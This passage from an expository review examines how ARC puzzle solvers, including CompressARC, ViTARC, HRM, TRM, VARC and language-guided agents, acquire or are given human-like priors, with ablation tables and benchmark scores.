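- Black is the background and doesn't take part in the exchange of colours.
- The answer contains no colour that is absent from the rest of the puzzle.
- If every demonstrated output is the same size as its input, so is the answer. Otherwise, if all the outputs are the same size as one another, the answer has that size too.

These assumptions strongly affect which puzzles a network can handle. Of the 400 training puzzles, Xu and Miikkulainen had to leave out 138 because the grid changes size. They dropped another 90 because the test contains a colour that the demonstrations don't, and their network learns about each colour separately. CompressARC can apply a rule to a new colour because its weights don't distinguish between colours.

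Liao and Gu acknowledge that the architecture is "heavily engineered". They used the training puzzles to improve it, though never to train the network, and based its symmetries on the changes that ARC researchers commonly make to puzzles. They also set by hand how strongly information from one direction influences another: 1 for the same or the opposite direction, 0.4 at right angles and 0.2 on the diagonals. In their theory, this complexity is justified because the program has to include the architecture only once for the whole collection, but needs separate seeds for each puzzle.

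CompressARC's score was 42% lower, in relative terms, on the evaluation set than on the training set, compared with 17% lower for people given two attempts. CompressARC carries no weights over from one puzzle to another, so learning from earlier puzzles can't explain the gap. Either the evaluation puzzles are especially hard for this kind of network, or the design suits the puzzles its designers had studied.

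### What CompressARC can and cannot do

Liao and Gu list abilities that CompressARC has shown on particular training puzzles and others that it seems to lack. They give no success rate for each ability, so the lists are only a rough guide. The table sorts the abilities by Chollet's four groups of priors.

| Group | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Detect adjacent cells and cells of the same colour; identify parts of a shape | Tell whether cells form one connected whole |
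| Goals | Nothing listed | Plan, or simulate what an agent would do |
| Number | Nothing listed | Count |
| Geometry and topology | Join dots with straight or diagonal lines; fill in missing areas; crop; move a shape a short way | Rotate, reflect, rescale or duplicate a shape; move it a long way; continue a pattern over a long distance |
| None of these | Assign a colour to an operation or to an example | Pair colours with each other; repeat an operation many times |

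CompressARC's built-in equivariance to rotation and reflection guarantees that if someone rotates or reflects a whole puzzle, the network will treat it as the same puzzle in a new orientation. However, the network can't rotate or reflect a shape within a puzzle. A puzzle whose rule is "turn the shape" needs an operation that produces a turned copy of a shape, and CompressARC has none. Its geometrical prior therefore differs from the one on Chollet's list, which covers transformations that a solver can recognise and carry out within a puzzle.

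The network has only fragments of the object prior. It can use whether two cells touch, but it can't reliably follow a chain of touching cells to find where a shape ends. Sometimes it manages without the rest of the prior. In one puzzle with blue squares on a light blue background, the solver has to draw magenta rays from the centre of each square to the edges, passing behind any other squares. During training, CompressARC's description came to mark the centre of each square with a small plus sign. The information in the table holding these marks was still shrinking when training stopped, probably because the network was replacing the plus signs with single cells, which take fewer bits. The network had no built-in command for finding objects, but training it to shorten its description produced something like a list of their locations.

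The abilities the network lacks correspond to parts missing from its architecture. Liao and Gu believe that each thing it can do comes from particular layers they designed for that purpose. They tried to add an operation for copying shapes, because many ARC puzzles need one, but the obvious candidate amplified noise. A modified version worked on toy puzzles but not well enough on real ones, so they gave up on it.

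Some of CompressARC's failures have causes other than missing core knowledge. In one training puzzle, the solver must draw a spiral that winds from the edge of the grid to the middle. CompressARC draws the first part correctly and then guesses, because its layers don't carry a pattern far enough. Xu and Miikkulainen's cellular automaton solves the puzzle with about 10,000 parameters, and after longer training on the same small examples it drew a correct spiral on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. It can do this because it applies one local rule repeatedly. Repeating a local rule is also a strong prior, but psychologists don't include it in the core knowledge they attribute to infants.

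### Fairness, efficiency and necessity again

CompressARC doesn't bear directly on the fairness claim, but it shows how hard it is to match a machine's priors to a person's. The network can't count, as a person can, but it has a built-in assumption, which a person lacks, that an ARC answer won't contain new colours. Chollet wanted ARC to measure "developer-aware generalisation", where a puzzle is new to both the system and its developers. So, as with Ferré's solver, the network's priors include whatever its designers learned from the training puzzles and built into it, and nobody has worked out how much that is.

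This case weakens the efficiency claim but doesn't refute it. CompressARC learned rules from about three demonstrations with little of the object prior and none of the priors about number and goals, so a learner doesn't need the full list to learn from so few examples. But it solved only 20% of the evaluation puzzles, while people solved 60.2% with the same number of guesses, and some of its known weaknesses are in abilities it wasn't given. The cellular automata show that a learner whose priors match the puzzles poorly can fit the demonstrations and still fail the test. Xu and Miikkulainen's networks fitted the demonstrations almost perfectly on 95 puzzles, but only about 12 of those networks also got the test right. Ferré's solver, which uses a hand-written language, got the test right on 57 of the 69 puzzles whose demonstrations it fitted. The contrast is large, though the puzzles and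 methods differ.

CompressARC's 20% score is weak evidence against Chollet's doubts about simplicity as a prior, because its loss leaves out the weights, which hold most of the program, and VARC scored higher without a preference for simplicity.

The result counts most against the claim that the tasks can't be solved at all without human priors. CompressARC solved 80 evaluation puzzles, apparently without the ability to count or represent an agent, so those puzzles require neither ability. It is still unknown whether the 320 puzzles it failed require them.

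One objection is that human priors entered CompressARC through its designers. mvakde makes a version of this objection, arguing that when a trick is designed by hand, some of the intelligence is the designer's and not the model's. The objection is correct but limited. Two people studied several hundred puzzles that another person had written, saw what their network couldn't do, and changed the network in response, so it is a mistake to present CompressARC as a blank slate.

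But people can build assumptions into a network that they weren't born with and don't even use when they solve the puzzles. The symmetries of a square grid are facts of mathematics. The rules about output sizes and new colours come from the habits of ARC's puzzle writers, which an infant couldn't know. Exchanging the colours is useful because colours in ARC are mostly arbitrary labels, and a network's designer could learn this from the file format, which stores them as digits. Of the assumptions Liao and Gu built in, the one that neighbouring cells are related comes closest to an infant's idea of an object, and networks for processing photographs have relied on it for decades.

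## Small networks trained only on ARC puzzles

CompressARC trains on a single puzzle, so it cannot learn its assumptions from others. A network that trains on several hundred puzzles might learn ideas such as contact or symmetry from them. In 2019, Chollet similarly proposed using ARC's training set to familiarise an algorithm with core knowledge. Since 2024, several groups have trained small networks only on ARC puzzles, starting from random weights. Any priors in these networks must come from their design, the puzzles, or how the researchers prepared the puzzles.

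### A million examples of one puzzle

With enough examples, a network might need no special priors. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, tested this on the 400 training puzzles. For each puzzle, they trained a separate vision transformer on about a million input and output grids generated with Hodel's code, then tested it on 1,000 new ones. A vision transformer is a standard network for images that divides a picture into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence every other.

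The standard network solved only 18% of the test examples. It already treated each cell as a separate patch, so its view of the grid wasn't too coarse. Many of its answers had the wrong size. The network received each grid as a single line of cells, with blank filler at the end. The cell below a given cell comes five places later in the line if the grid is five cells wide and nine places later if it is nine cells wide, so no fixed distance in the line corresponds to "below".

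Li and colleagues corrected this in two stages, and named the result ViTARC. They first placed every grid in a large square of fixed size, marked the ends of its rows and its outer edges with special symbols, and gave each cell a code for its row and column. This version solved 66%. They then made three more additions:

- Relative position codes adjust the influence of one cell on another according to the distance between them.
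- A mixer lets training decide how much a cell's position counts compared with its colour.
- Object codes come from an ordinary image-processing program, which outlines the shapes in the grid, puts a box around each, and numbers the cells by box.

The complete network solved 75%, and at least 95% on more than half of the puzzles. Li and colleagues measured the effect of the additions by removing them one at a time on a sample of 100 puzzles.

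| Version | Test examples solved |
|---|---|
| Standard vision transformer | 16.0% |
| First stage only | 67.3% |
| First stage without the edge and row markers | 62.7% |
| Complete network | 78.8% |
| Complete, without object codes | 75.4% |
| Complete, without the mixer | 73.0% |
| Complete, without relative position codes | 60.8% |

The object codes are the addition closest to core knowledge, and on average they contributed least. They improved the score on 42 of the 100 puzzles and lowered it on 38, though the gains were larger than the losses. On one puzzle, the score rose from 2% to 100%. Another large gain came on a puzzle where red cells that touch only at their corners form a single shape, as people would naturally assume. So the object codes were decisive for a few puzzles and made little difference to most. The network had probably learned what it needed to know about objects from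 its million examples.

The usual argument for priors is that a few demonstrations fit too many rules. The standard network failed even with a million examples, which rule out nearly all the wrong rules, so a prior can also determine whether training finds the right rule when the data are enough to identify it. The prior that made the difference here was mostly that grids have rows and columns.

On ten puzzles, even the complete network solved only 0.5% of the test examples after training on half a million pairs, compared with 73% after a million. The main experiment used a single pass through the data. If this one did too, the smaller data sets also meant less training, and we can't tell whether the lower score came from having fewer examples or from training less. ViTARC also learns one puzzle at a time and cannot solve a puzzle it hasn't trained on.

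### One network for many puzzles

Four later solvers use the same weights for every puzzle. The network learns an embedding for each puzzle, a list of numbers that identifies it, and receives this along with the input grid. It receives each demonstration separately. For a new puzzle, it trains on the demonstrations until the new embedding and the adjusted weights give the right outputs, then receives the test input with the same embedding. According to *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), the embedding is the only link between the demonstrations and the test input in two of these solvers.

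Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how much one of the solvers depends on the puzzle embedding. With the correct embeddings, the network solved 40% of the public evaluation puzzles. With a blank embedding or another puzzle's embedding, it solved none. They suggest that the embedding acts as a key to a program for the puzzle, which the shared network interprets and runs. If so, the shared weights serve as a domain-specific language. A rule would be easy to learn if some embedding already makes the network apply it, and the other puzzles would help determine which rules those are.

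The four solvers differ mainly in the network that does the interpreting.

**The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM).** *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a network of 27 million weights with a design based on the brain. One module updates slowly and is meant to plan, while another updates quickly and handles details. The network then feeds its result back into itself several times to refine the answer.

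**The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM).** *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network. It keeps the input, a current answer and a set of working notes. In each cycle, it updates the notes six times and then the answer once. A round consists of three cycles, and the network runs for up to 16 rounds. It has 7 million weights, not counting the embeddings. Each puzzle has about a thousand altered versions, and each version has its own embedding. With embeddings included, mvakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* conservatively estimates the total at more than 300 million.

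**Vision ARC (VARC)**, described in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* by Hu, Cy and colleagues, treats a puzzle as turning one image into another. It enlarges each grid by a random whole-number factor, places it at a random position on a 64-by-64-pixel canvas, and feeds the canvas to a vision transformer with 18 million weights. The network trains first on the 400 training puzzles, then separately on each new puzzle for about 70 seconds.

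**mvakde's transformer.** In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde trains an ordinary transformer that generates its answer one cell at a time, as a language model generates words. Its position codes give each cell's row, column and grid, so that corresponding cells of the input and output line up. Training takes an hour and a half on a consumer graphics card and uses both the training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles' demonstrations.

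All four had two guesses per puzzle, and the ARC-AGI-1 scores are for the public evaluation set.

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| VARC | 54.5% | 8.3% |
| VARC, several networks voting | 60.4% | 11.1% |
| mvakde's transformer | 44% | 7% |

The combined VARC networks match the 60.2% that LeGris and colleagues measured for people with two guesses. HRM scored lower, at 32% and 2%, when ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private sets. The public and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-1 differ in difficulty, which may explain part of the drop. ARC Prize expected HRM to score 10% or less if it had overfitted to the public puzzles.

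### Recursion and position codes

The brain-like design that drew attention to HRM contributed little to its score. When ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about five points of the original. Refining the answer mattered more. A single round of refinement added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training, since a network trained with up to 16 passes gained more than 15 points even when limited to one pass at test time.

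TRM shows a similar pattern. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that it already scored 38.25% after its first cycle and reached 40.5% at the end. mvakde's transformer scores about as high as TRM without a refinement loop, so repeated refinement is evidently not needed to reach this level.

These networks depend more on information about two-dimensional space. Hu and colleagues started from a version of VARC that numbers the cells along a single line and scores 26.8%. Codes for row and column raised this to 32.8%, and codes for relative position in both directions raised it to 43.0%. In mvakde's transformer, numbering the cells along a line reduced the score from 44% to 24%. These differences of 16 and 20 points are among the largest in any of the studies.

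The loss is much smaller if other parts of the design supply the same information. Replacing VARC's two-dimensional relative codes with one-dimensional ones in the finished network lowered its score only from 54.5% to 51.0%. That network also used patches of 2 by 2 pixels, which group neighbouring cells, and was trained on grids placed all over the canvas. Tests that remove one prior at a time can therefore underestimate its importance.

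A less obvious prior is that the same operations should apply everywhere in the grid. TRM normally uses attention, which has the same weights at every position. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried a version with separate weights for different positions. It did better on Sudoku, where the grid is always 9 by 9, but scored 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 44.6% for the version with attention. A network with separate weights must learn the same operation repeatedly for different positions in a grid of up to 900 cells.

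### Augmentation as a prior

All four solvers train on altered copies of the puzzles. A square grid has eight orientations, counting reflections, and the nine colours other than black can be swapped with one another in 362,880 ways. Each puzzle thus has about 2.9 million versions, and HRM and TRM use a thousand of them.

If a rule *f* turns the grid *x* into *y*, and *g* is a rotation or an exchange of colours, then the altered copy is an example of a related rule:

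$$f_g = g \circ f \circ g^{-1}, \qquad f_g(gx) = gy.$$

If *f* makes objects fall to the bottom of the grid and *g* is a quarter turn, *f<sub>g</sub>* makes them move to one side. A network that trains on both has been taught to treat the two rules as about equally likely, so that

$$P(f) \approx P(f_g).$$

This is a prior from the researchers, who know that ARC uses all directions and mostly treats colours as arbitrary labels. CompressARC has nearly the same assumption built into its architecture. Here the researchers supply it through the data, which makes it easier to overlook.

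VARC's random enlargement adds another prior. Suppose the gap in the red and blue puzzle is four cells wide in every demonstration. When each cell becomes a block of 2 by 2 pixels, the red shape moves eight pixels, and with blocks of 3 by 3 it moves twelve. VARC uses the same embedding for all these versions. "Move until it touches" fits every version, while a rule about distance also requires determining how much the grid has been enlarged. Both rules fit the original demonstrations, but the enlarged copies make the first one simpler. Random placement on the canvas raised VARC's score by 2.9 points, and random enlargement raised it by another 6.2.

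Wang and colleagues used a thousand copies of each puzzle, but ARC Prize found that HRM did almost as well with 300 and came within 4% of its best score with only 30. ARC Prize did not test rotations and recolourings separately, so we don't know which of the two priors HRM relies on more.

At test time, the solvers also solve many altered copies of the test input, convert the answers back to the original orientation and colours, and submit the most common ones. For TRM, voting over a thousand versions raised the score with one guess from 29.25% to 40%. For VARC, voting over 510 versions raised it from 35.9% to 49.8%. Voting presumably works because the correct rule gives the same answer in every version, while mistakes tend to differ. For HRM, however, the altered copies helped more in training than in voting.

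mvakde objects to augmentation, as to other tricks designed by hand, and adds that it can contradict a puzzle's own rule. Colours aren't always interchangeable, and a network trained on recoloured copies may learn the wrong one as the colour to fill with. A good enough learner, on this view, would work out the symmetries from the puzzles. mvakde's own transformer still uses both kinds of copy, although mvakde says that a surprising amount of its performance survives without them.

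mvakde also expected that learning to predict the input grids as well as the outputs would help a model find patterns in the test input. The earlier model did this and scored about 40%, but the later one, which predicts only the outputs, did slightly better, at 44%.

### What the other puzzles teach

The best evidence that a network can learn priors from ARC comes from removing the other puzzles from its training. The first column of the table gives the score of a network that trains on each evaluation puzzle separately. The second gives the score when the network trains on the demonstrations of all the evaluation puzzles together, and the third gives the score when it also uses the training set. For some of the solvers, the third column also includes training on the 160 puzzles of ConceptARC, a related collection. For the score in that column, VARC trained on the training set first and then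 on each evaluation puzzle separately, while the other three solvers trained on everything together. When VARC trained on the training set and then on all the evaluation puzzles together, it scored only 44.8%.

| Solver | One puzzle alone | All evaluation puzzles together | With the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | not tested | 31% | 41% |
| TRM | 19.6% | not tested | 44.6% |
| VARC | 26.4% | 29.1% | 54.5% |
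| mvakde's transformer | 20% | not tested | 44% |

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck reported the TRM score for training on one puzzle alone, and they also got VARC to 35.5% under the same condition by training it for longer. ARC Prize predicted that HRM would fall to about CompressARC's level if it trained on each puzzle separately. TRM and mvakde's transformer did fall to about that level, which suggests that a network can easily get about 20% from a single puzzle and its altered copies.

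Other puzzles add 19 to 28 points to this, depending on the solver and which VARC result we use. Training on a few hundred other ARC puzzles therefore helps a network learn a new rule from three demonstrations. HRM's smaller loss of ten points is consistent with this, because it could still learn from 399 other evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize concluded from the same result that most of HRM's performance comes from memorising solutions to the particular puzzles on the test. "Memorising" is a harsh word, since the network never sees the test outputs, but even the full HRM does get three-quarters of its score without the training set.

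When both networks learned all the evaluation puzzles together, the training set added about 16 points to VARC's score and 10 to HRM's. VARC may have gained more because Hu and colleagues used Hodel's code to generate 1,000 further examples of each training puzzle. To write that code, Hodel had to understand every puzzle and decide what could vary without changing the rule, so VARC received more human knowledge than "trained only on ARC" suggests. But generated examples can't be essential to such gains, since mvakde avoids them and still gains 24 points from the other puzzles.

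When Hu and colleagues mapped VARC's 400 puzzle embeddings, puzzles with similar rules often lay close together. One neighbouring pair involved colouring, and another involved marking the cells that are black in both of two grids. Nobody had labelled these puzzles as related. A few such pairs are only suggestive evidence of what VARC learns, and they don't show that it represents objects as people do.

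ARC's designers intended this kind of learning. ARC Prize describes the 1,000 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 as "designed to expose and teach Core Knowledge Priors". mvakde goes further, saying that every concept in the evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 is already present in the training set. In an earlier post, mvakde said "almost all" and gave hidden objects, symmetry and colour swaps as examples. Neither post includes a count, which would depend on what one treats as a single concept.

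If mvakde is roughly right, the evaluation puzzles test whether a solver can use a few demonstrations to identify familiar concepts and recombine them. That is a fair test of learning a new rule, and close to what Chollet wanted. But success on these puzzles is no evidence that the networks could learn from three demonstrations if a puzzle required a concept missing from the training set. Familiarity with the concepts is also not enough, since each of these networks fails on at least two-fifths of the evaluation puzzles.

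The results are strong evidence against the idea that someone has to hard-code core knowledge. They fit the efficiency claim well, since these networks do much better when they get extra experience from other puzzles. The 400 puzzles, with an average of 3.3 demonstrations each, contain only about 1,300 pairs of grids. That is far less than a child sees in a day, although the networks go through the pairs many times and in many altered versions.

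The puzzles are also unusually good training material, because people designed every one, choosing rules that other people would find natural and leaving out almost everything irrelevant. The networks are trained without any words or pictures of people, but they learn from a large sample of human choices about which rules are worth considering. Their results therefore show that a learner can get human priors from the puzzles, but not whether it could manage without them.

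Researchers could separate the two possibilities by training the same network on puzzles whose rules a computer had drawn at random from a very general language, and then testing it on ARC. If it did as well as a network trained on human puzzles, general experience of rules on grids would be enough. If it did much worse, success would depend on the human selection of rules. None of these groups reports such a test.

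### The fall on ARC-AGI-2

Three of the four solvers score about a sixth as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, and HRM scores about an eighth as high. People's scores show no such drop. They averaged 60.2% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and, according to Chollet and colleagues, 66% on the ARC-AGI-2 set, though the two tests differed in pay, setting and choice of puzzles.

The choice of puzzles may partly explain this. ARC-AGI-2's designers left out puzzles that were too easy for brute-force search, and in doing so they may have removed some that small networks can solve. The new puzzles also combine several rules, or have a rule that applies differently depending on the context.

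As a rough estimate, if a network gets a single rule right half the time, and its successes on different rules are independent, it will get three rules right together in 12.5% of cases and four in about 6%. Since one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, a solver could apply each concept in ARC-AGI-2 about as well as it applies those in ARC-AGI-1 and still score between 5% and 10%.

A shortage of training puzzles seems a less likely cause. Hu and colleagues trained VARC only on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, then tested it on ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 8.3%. TRM also trained on the 1,000 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and scored 7.8%. The networks are different, so this evidence is only indirect, but having more puzzles evidently didn't solve the problem for TRM.

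The more likely difficulty is combining what the networks have learned. In a hand-written language, any command can follow any other, so a program can crop, rescale and then fit shapes into holes without needing new commands. The shared network may have learned to crop for one puzzle and to rescale for another, but there is no guarantee that any embedding will make it do both in order. AlexNot, with its hand-written priors, scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, higher than any of these networks, although VARC scored far above Wind's and Ferré's programs on ARC-AGI-1. Neural networks can handle such combinations, since systems pretrained on human text now solve most of ARC-AGI-2, but those systems have learned from vastly more data than a thousand puzzles.

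## Agents that learn human assumptions from language

The small networks trained on ARC could get human assumptions only from their designers and from the puzzles. People also reveal their assumptions when they describe things. Someone who calls a pattern "a U shape" tells us how they grouped the coloured cells, as well as which cells are coloured. If a network can learn from such descriptions, language is another way to give a solver human priors.

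### A game with hidden patterns

*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compares people with neural networks on a simple game. The player sees a 7 by 7 grid in which every tile but one red one is covered, and uncovers tiles one at a time, trying to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. One of eight rules, such as symmetry, a rectangle or a zigzag, determines where the red tiles are. A player who recognises the corner of a rectangle can guess where the rest of it is.

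A network could also do well by learning which tiles tend to be red together, without learning anything like the idea of a rectangle. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers made control boards. They trained a separate network to predict one hidden tile from the other 48, then used its predictions to reset every tile of a random board in turn, going over the whole board 20 times. With a few exceptions, the finished boards matched the original, rule-generated boards in their balance of red and blue and how often neighbouring tiles had the same colour, but no rule had produced them. People did better on the rule-generated boards, while the agents, which had trained on each type of board, did slightly better on the control boards.

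Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, then tried to make agents play more like people. This time they got the patterns from people instead of from rules. They showed someone a 4 by 4 board with one tile covered and asked which colour the tile should be if "a very simple rule" had produced the board. The next person saw the resulting board with a different tile covered. In this way, 272 people gradually turned random boards into patterns that seemed natural to them, and the researchers kept the 500 most frequent.

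They made the control boards as before, using a network that could predict a hidden tile on people's boards with over 99% accuracy. It started from random boards, which looked like nothing it had trained on, so the control boards reflect the network's own assumptions, much as the other boards reflect people's.

### Training alongside descriptions

Every agent practised on people's boards for a million games, and the researchers then tested it on new boards of both kinds. Some agents had a second job during training. While playing, they also had to predict a list of numbers that represented the hidden board. Training reduced the sum

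$$L = L_{\text{game}} + c \cdot \mathrm{MSE}(\hat{\psi}, \psi),$$

where ψ is the list of numbers, ψ̂ is the agent's prediction, MSE is the average squared difference between them, and *c* sets how much the second job counts. The agent never reads a description. A description can affect it only by changing what the network learns to represent.

Kumar and colleagues compared several sources for these numbers:

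- Human descriptions. Participants described each board in enough detail for someone else to redraw it, and RoBERTa, a language model, converted each description into 768 numbers.
- Synthetic descriptions, which list the row and column of every red tile. RoBERTa converted these too.
- Programs. DreamCoder, a program-synthesis system, wrote programs that draw the board with a pen that can move forward, turn and lift. In one version, it could also add new commands made from pieces that its programs kept reusing. The numbers came from the network that guides its search.
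- The 16 tiles of the board itself.

| What the agent also had to predict | Boards on which it did better | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Control boards | < 0.0001 |
| The tiles | No significant difference | 0.252 |
| Synthetic descriptions | Control boards | 0.0016 |
| Programs with basic commands only | No significant difference | 0.11 |
| Programs with added commands | People's boards | < 0.0001 |
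| Human descriptions | People's boards | < 0.0001 |

The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of board had no effect. Human players also did better on people's boards, so only the last two kinds of agent showed the same pattern as humans.

The agents trained with human descriptions had the best score on people's boards, but on the control boards they did worse than the agents with no second task (*p* = 0.021). The descriptions therefore gave the agents a prior, rather than just making them better players in general. The prior improved their play on boards that fit its assumptions and harmed it on boards that didn't.

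All the agents were trained on boards that people had chosen, so such training was not enough to produce the human pattern. This raises a doubt about the small networks trained on ARC puzzles, which nobody tested on matched controls. They may have learned statistical patterns that usually accompany the rules instead of the rules themselves.

The experiment was limited to boards of 16 tiles, which leave little room for complicated ideas. The descriptions also reached the agent through RoBERTa, which had already learned how people use words such as "line" and "square" from a large amount of human text. RoBERTa alone can't explain the result, because the synthetic descriptions went through it too. But we don't know how well the human descriptions would have worked without it.

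### Would any short description do?

The human descriptions were on average shorter than the synthetic ones, and DreamCoder's programs were shorter when it could add commands. So perhaps the agents benefited from short descriptions, and it didn't matter that people had written them.

The programs support this reading, since they had the same effect as human descriptions but contained no English. Boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs, but only if DreamCoder could add commands. One of the commands it added draws the figure that people called a U shape.

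A description is useful here if it is short because it reuses parts that many boards share. Brevity alone is not enough. The 16 tiles take only 16 bits, far fewer than an English sentence, but predicting them did not produce the human pattern. Numbering the 500 boards would take just nine bits per board, but an agent would learn nothing about lines or shapes from the numbers. DreamCoder found shared parts in boards that people had chosen, so its commands also came from human preferences, though not through words.

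Kumar and colleagues accept that synthetic text might work if it contained the right abstractions, but someone would first have to come up with them. A good test would be to let DreamCoder build its commands from the control boards, but the researchers don't report doing this. If those commands also made agents play like people, it would not matter whether the boards came from people.

A more recent experiment used no human descriptions. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, trained two networks to invent a code. The first network sees a few demonstrations of a rule on small coloured grids. Each rule combines up to three operations, such as rotating, recolouring or making cells fall. The network then sends eight symbols, which have no meaning at the start, from an alphabet of 32, for a total of at most 40 bits. The second network gets only these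 symbols and a new input grid, and has to produce the output.

When the sender learned only from whether the receiver had succeeded, the receiver got 15.8% of new three-step rules exactly right, compared with 19.2% when the sender could use unrestricted lists of numbers instead of symbols. The receiver almost always failed when given a message from a different puzzle, so the symbols conveyed information about the rule.

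Compact messages without any human words can thus communicate a rule. But when Capone trained the networks on ARC rules, the categories in the code bore little relation to people's English descriptions of the same rules. The system also handled only 3 of 80 unfamiliar ARC rules in easy versions, and none at the original difficulty. The low score may be due to the networks' small size. Still, the mismatch with English is evidence that a compact description need not carry human assumptions.

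### ARC puzzles in words

The descriptions that Capone used for comparison come from LARC, the "language-complete" version of ARC. Acquaviva and colleagues created it by turning the 400 training tasks into a game for two people. A describer sees the demonstrations and writes down what to expect in the input, how big the output should be, and how to make it. A builder, who sees only the description and a new input, has to draw the right output. After writing a description, the describer had to solve the task too, and the researchers discarded the description if the describer failed.

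For 354 of the tasks, or 88%, at least one description enabled a builder to succeed. This is less impressive than it sounds because builders succeeded only about half the time on average, describers could read earlier descriptions of the same task, and the researchers directed participants' effort towards finding one good description per task. *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge* (2024) calls the describers "surprisingly bad narrators" and criticizes the main results for focusing on the best performance on each task. Both criticisms are fair, but they concern how reliably people communicate. The result still shows that words can express nearly all of these rules well enough for another person to follow.

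Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions by what they contained. About half the phrases mentioned objects, and three-quarters of those also gave the position of one thing relative to another. Most of the operations on objects were graphical, such as colouring or drawing a line. Only 5% involved an imagined physical force, as in "The red object falls". The labels didn't cover goals or agents, so the counts can't show whether describers used the goal-directedness prior.

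Describers gave direct instructions, such as "Fill each enclosed hole with yellow", but about as often they framed the task by pointing out what to look at, or gave the builder a way to check the result, such as "You should end up with all blue boxes touching each other". Computer programs contain far fewer such additions. Describers seem to have expected that builders might misunderstand an instruction alone.

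One describer wrote that "the red shape needs to move until it is touching the blue cube". A flat grid has no cubes, but the builder can understand the sentence because they already know how to divide a grid into objects. A description from one person to another mostly indicates which shared assumptions to use and doesn't supply the assumptions themselves. But an agent that learns from hundreds of descriptions can find out which features people keep mentioning.

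### Machines that use the descriptions

Picking out the right concepts also helps a machine. Acquaviva and colleagues wrote a domain-specific language with 103 commands for their program synthesisers. If a description narrowed the choice to the ten relevant commands, the number of possible five-command sequences would fall from about 11.6 billion to 100,000.

The synthesisers gained very little from the descriptions. The table gives the best result for each kind of input on 183 test tasks, each of which a person had solved from a description.

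| Input | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Description only | 1 |
| Demonstrations only | 18 |
| Demonstrations and description | 22 |

The system reached a score of 22 only after the researchers trained it on artificial programs with English labels for each command. Without this training, adding descriptions lowered the score from 18 to 16. The researchers called the overall results "comically bad". When given only the description, the synthesiser could not test its programs against known answers. It also treated the text as a paraphrase of a program, so the framing and checks that helped people were likely to mislead it.

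These results are now out of date. In a later test by Acquaviva and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 109 of the 354 described tasks, doing best when it had both words and demonstrations, and current language models solve most ARC puzzles from the demonstrations alone. For the study of human priors, it matters more whether descriptions still help a network that has not trained on text.

*Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning* (Ye, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested this on VARC, the small network that treats ARC puzzles as images. The method resembles the one used in the tile game. The network was trained to match its representation of each puzzle to an encoded LARC description, then attempted the test puzzles without any text. With one guess, its score on the public evaluation set rose from 49.75% to 50.62%, or three to four more puzzles. With two guesses, it fell from 55.63% to 55.37%. The gain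 with one guess is tiny but may be real, since all three runs with descriptions beat all three without.

Ye and colleagues got the gain only after a large language model had condensed each description into a short statement of the rule. Using the original descriptions lowered the score by two points. They were often too long for the encoder, which cut them off.

The descriptions may have added so little because VARC had already learned from the puzzles they describe, along with many generated examples of each. The encoder may also have limited the gain. It came from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. When Acquaviva and colleagues tested whether CLIP could pick which of two LARC descriptions belonged to a grid, it was right only 64% of the time, and 56% with the colour words removed. Descriptions produced a human pattern in the tile game but have not yet led to a comparable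 improvement on ARC.

### Language as a prior and as evidence

Language can give a learner a prior, or it can serve as evidence about a particular task. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) uses it as a prior, given by

$$P(\text{program}) = \sum_{\text{sentences}} P(\text{sentence}) \, P(\text{program} \mid \text{sentence}).$$

A program is probable if it expresses something people are likely to say. The paper fits the probabilities of the sentences to human judgements and calls natural language "a vast reservoir of human concepts".

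However, the patterns that are easiest to describe aren't necessarily the easiest to see. In *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) had people pass patterns on 7 by 7 grids from one to the next, as in the game of telephone. In some chains, each person memorised a grid and redrew it. In others, one person described the grid and the next drew it from the description. The patterns that people described ended up simpler, and often became checkerboards, squares or stripes. In theory, if people had the same prior for words as for pictures, using descriptions would make no difference in the long run. The chains had only ten steps, and only one kind involved memory, so the evidence isn't conclusive. But an agent that learns from descriptions may acquire a version of human assumptions that is biased towards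 things that have names.

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, used language as evidence. People and a computer model learned ten simple video games, some with written advice from an earlier player. The model considers possible sets of rules for the game and weighs them by

$$P(\text{rules} \mid \text{play}, \text{advice}) \propto P(\text{play} \mid \text{rules}) \, P(\text{advice} \mid \text{rules}) \, P(\text{rules}).$$

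To estimate the middle factor, the model uses a language model to predict what someone who believed those rules would write, so it includes a model of how people think. With human advice, the median number of lives needed fell from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. But 11% of the messages contained errors. After a false warning about harmless green blocks, both a person and the model avoided them for the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times.

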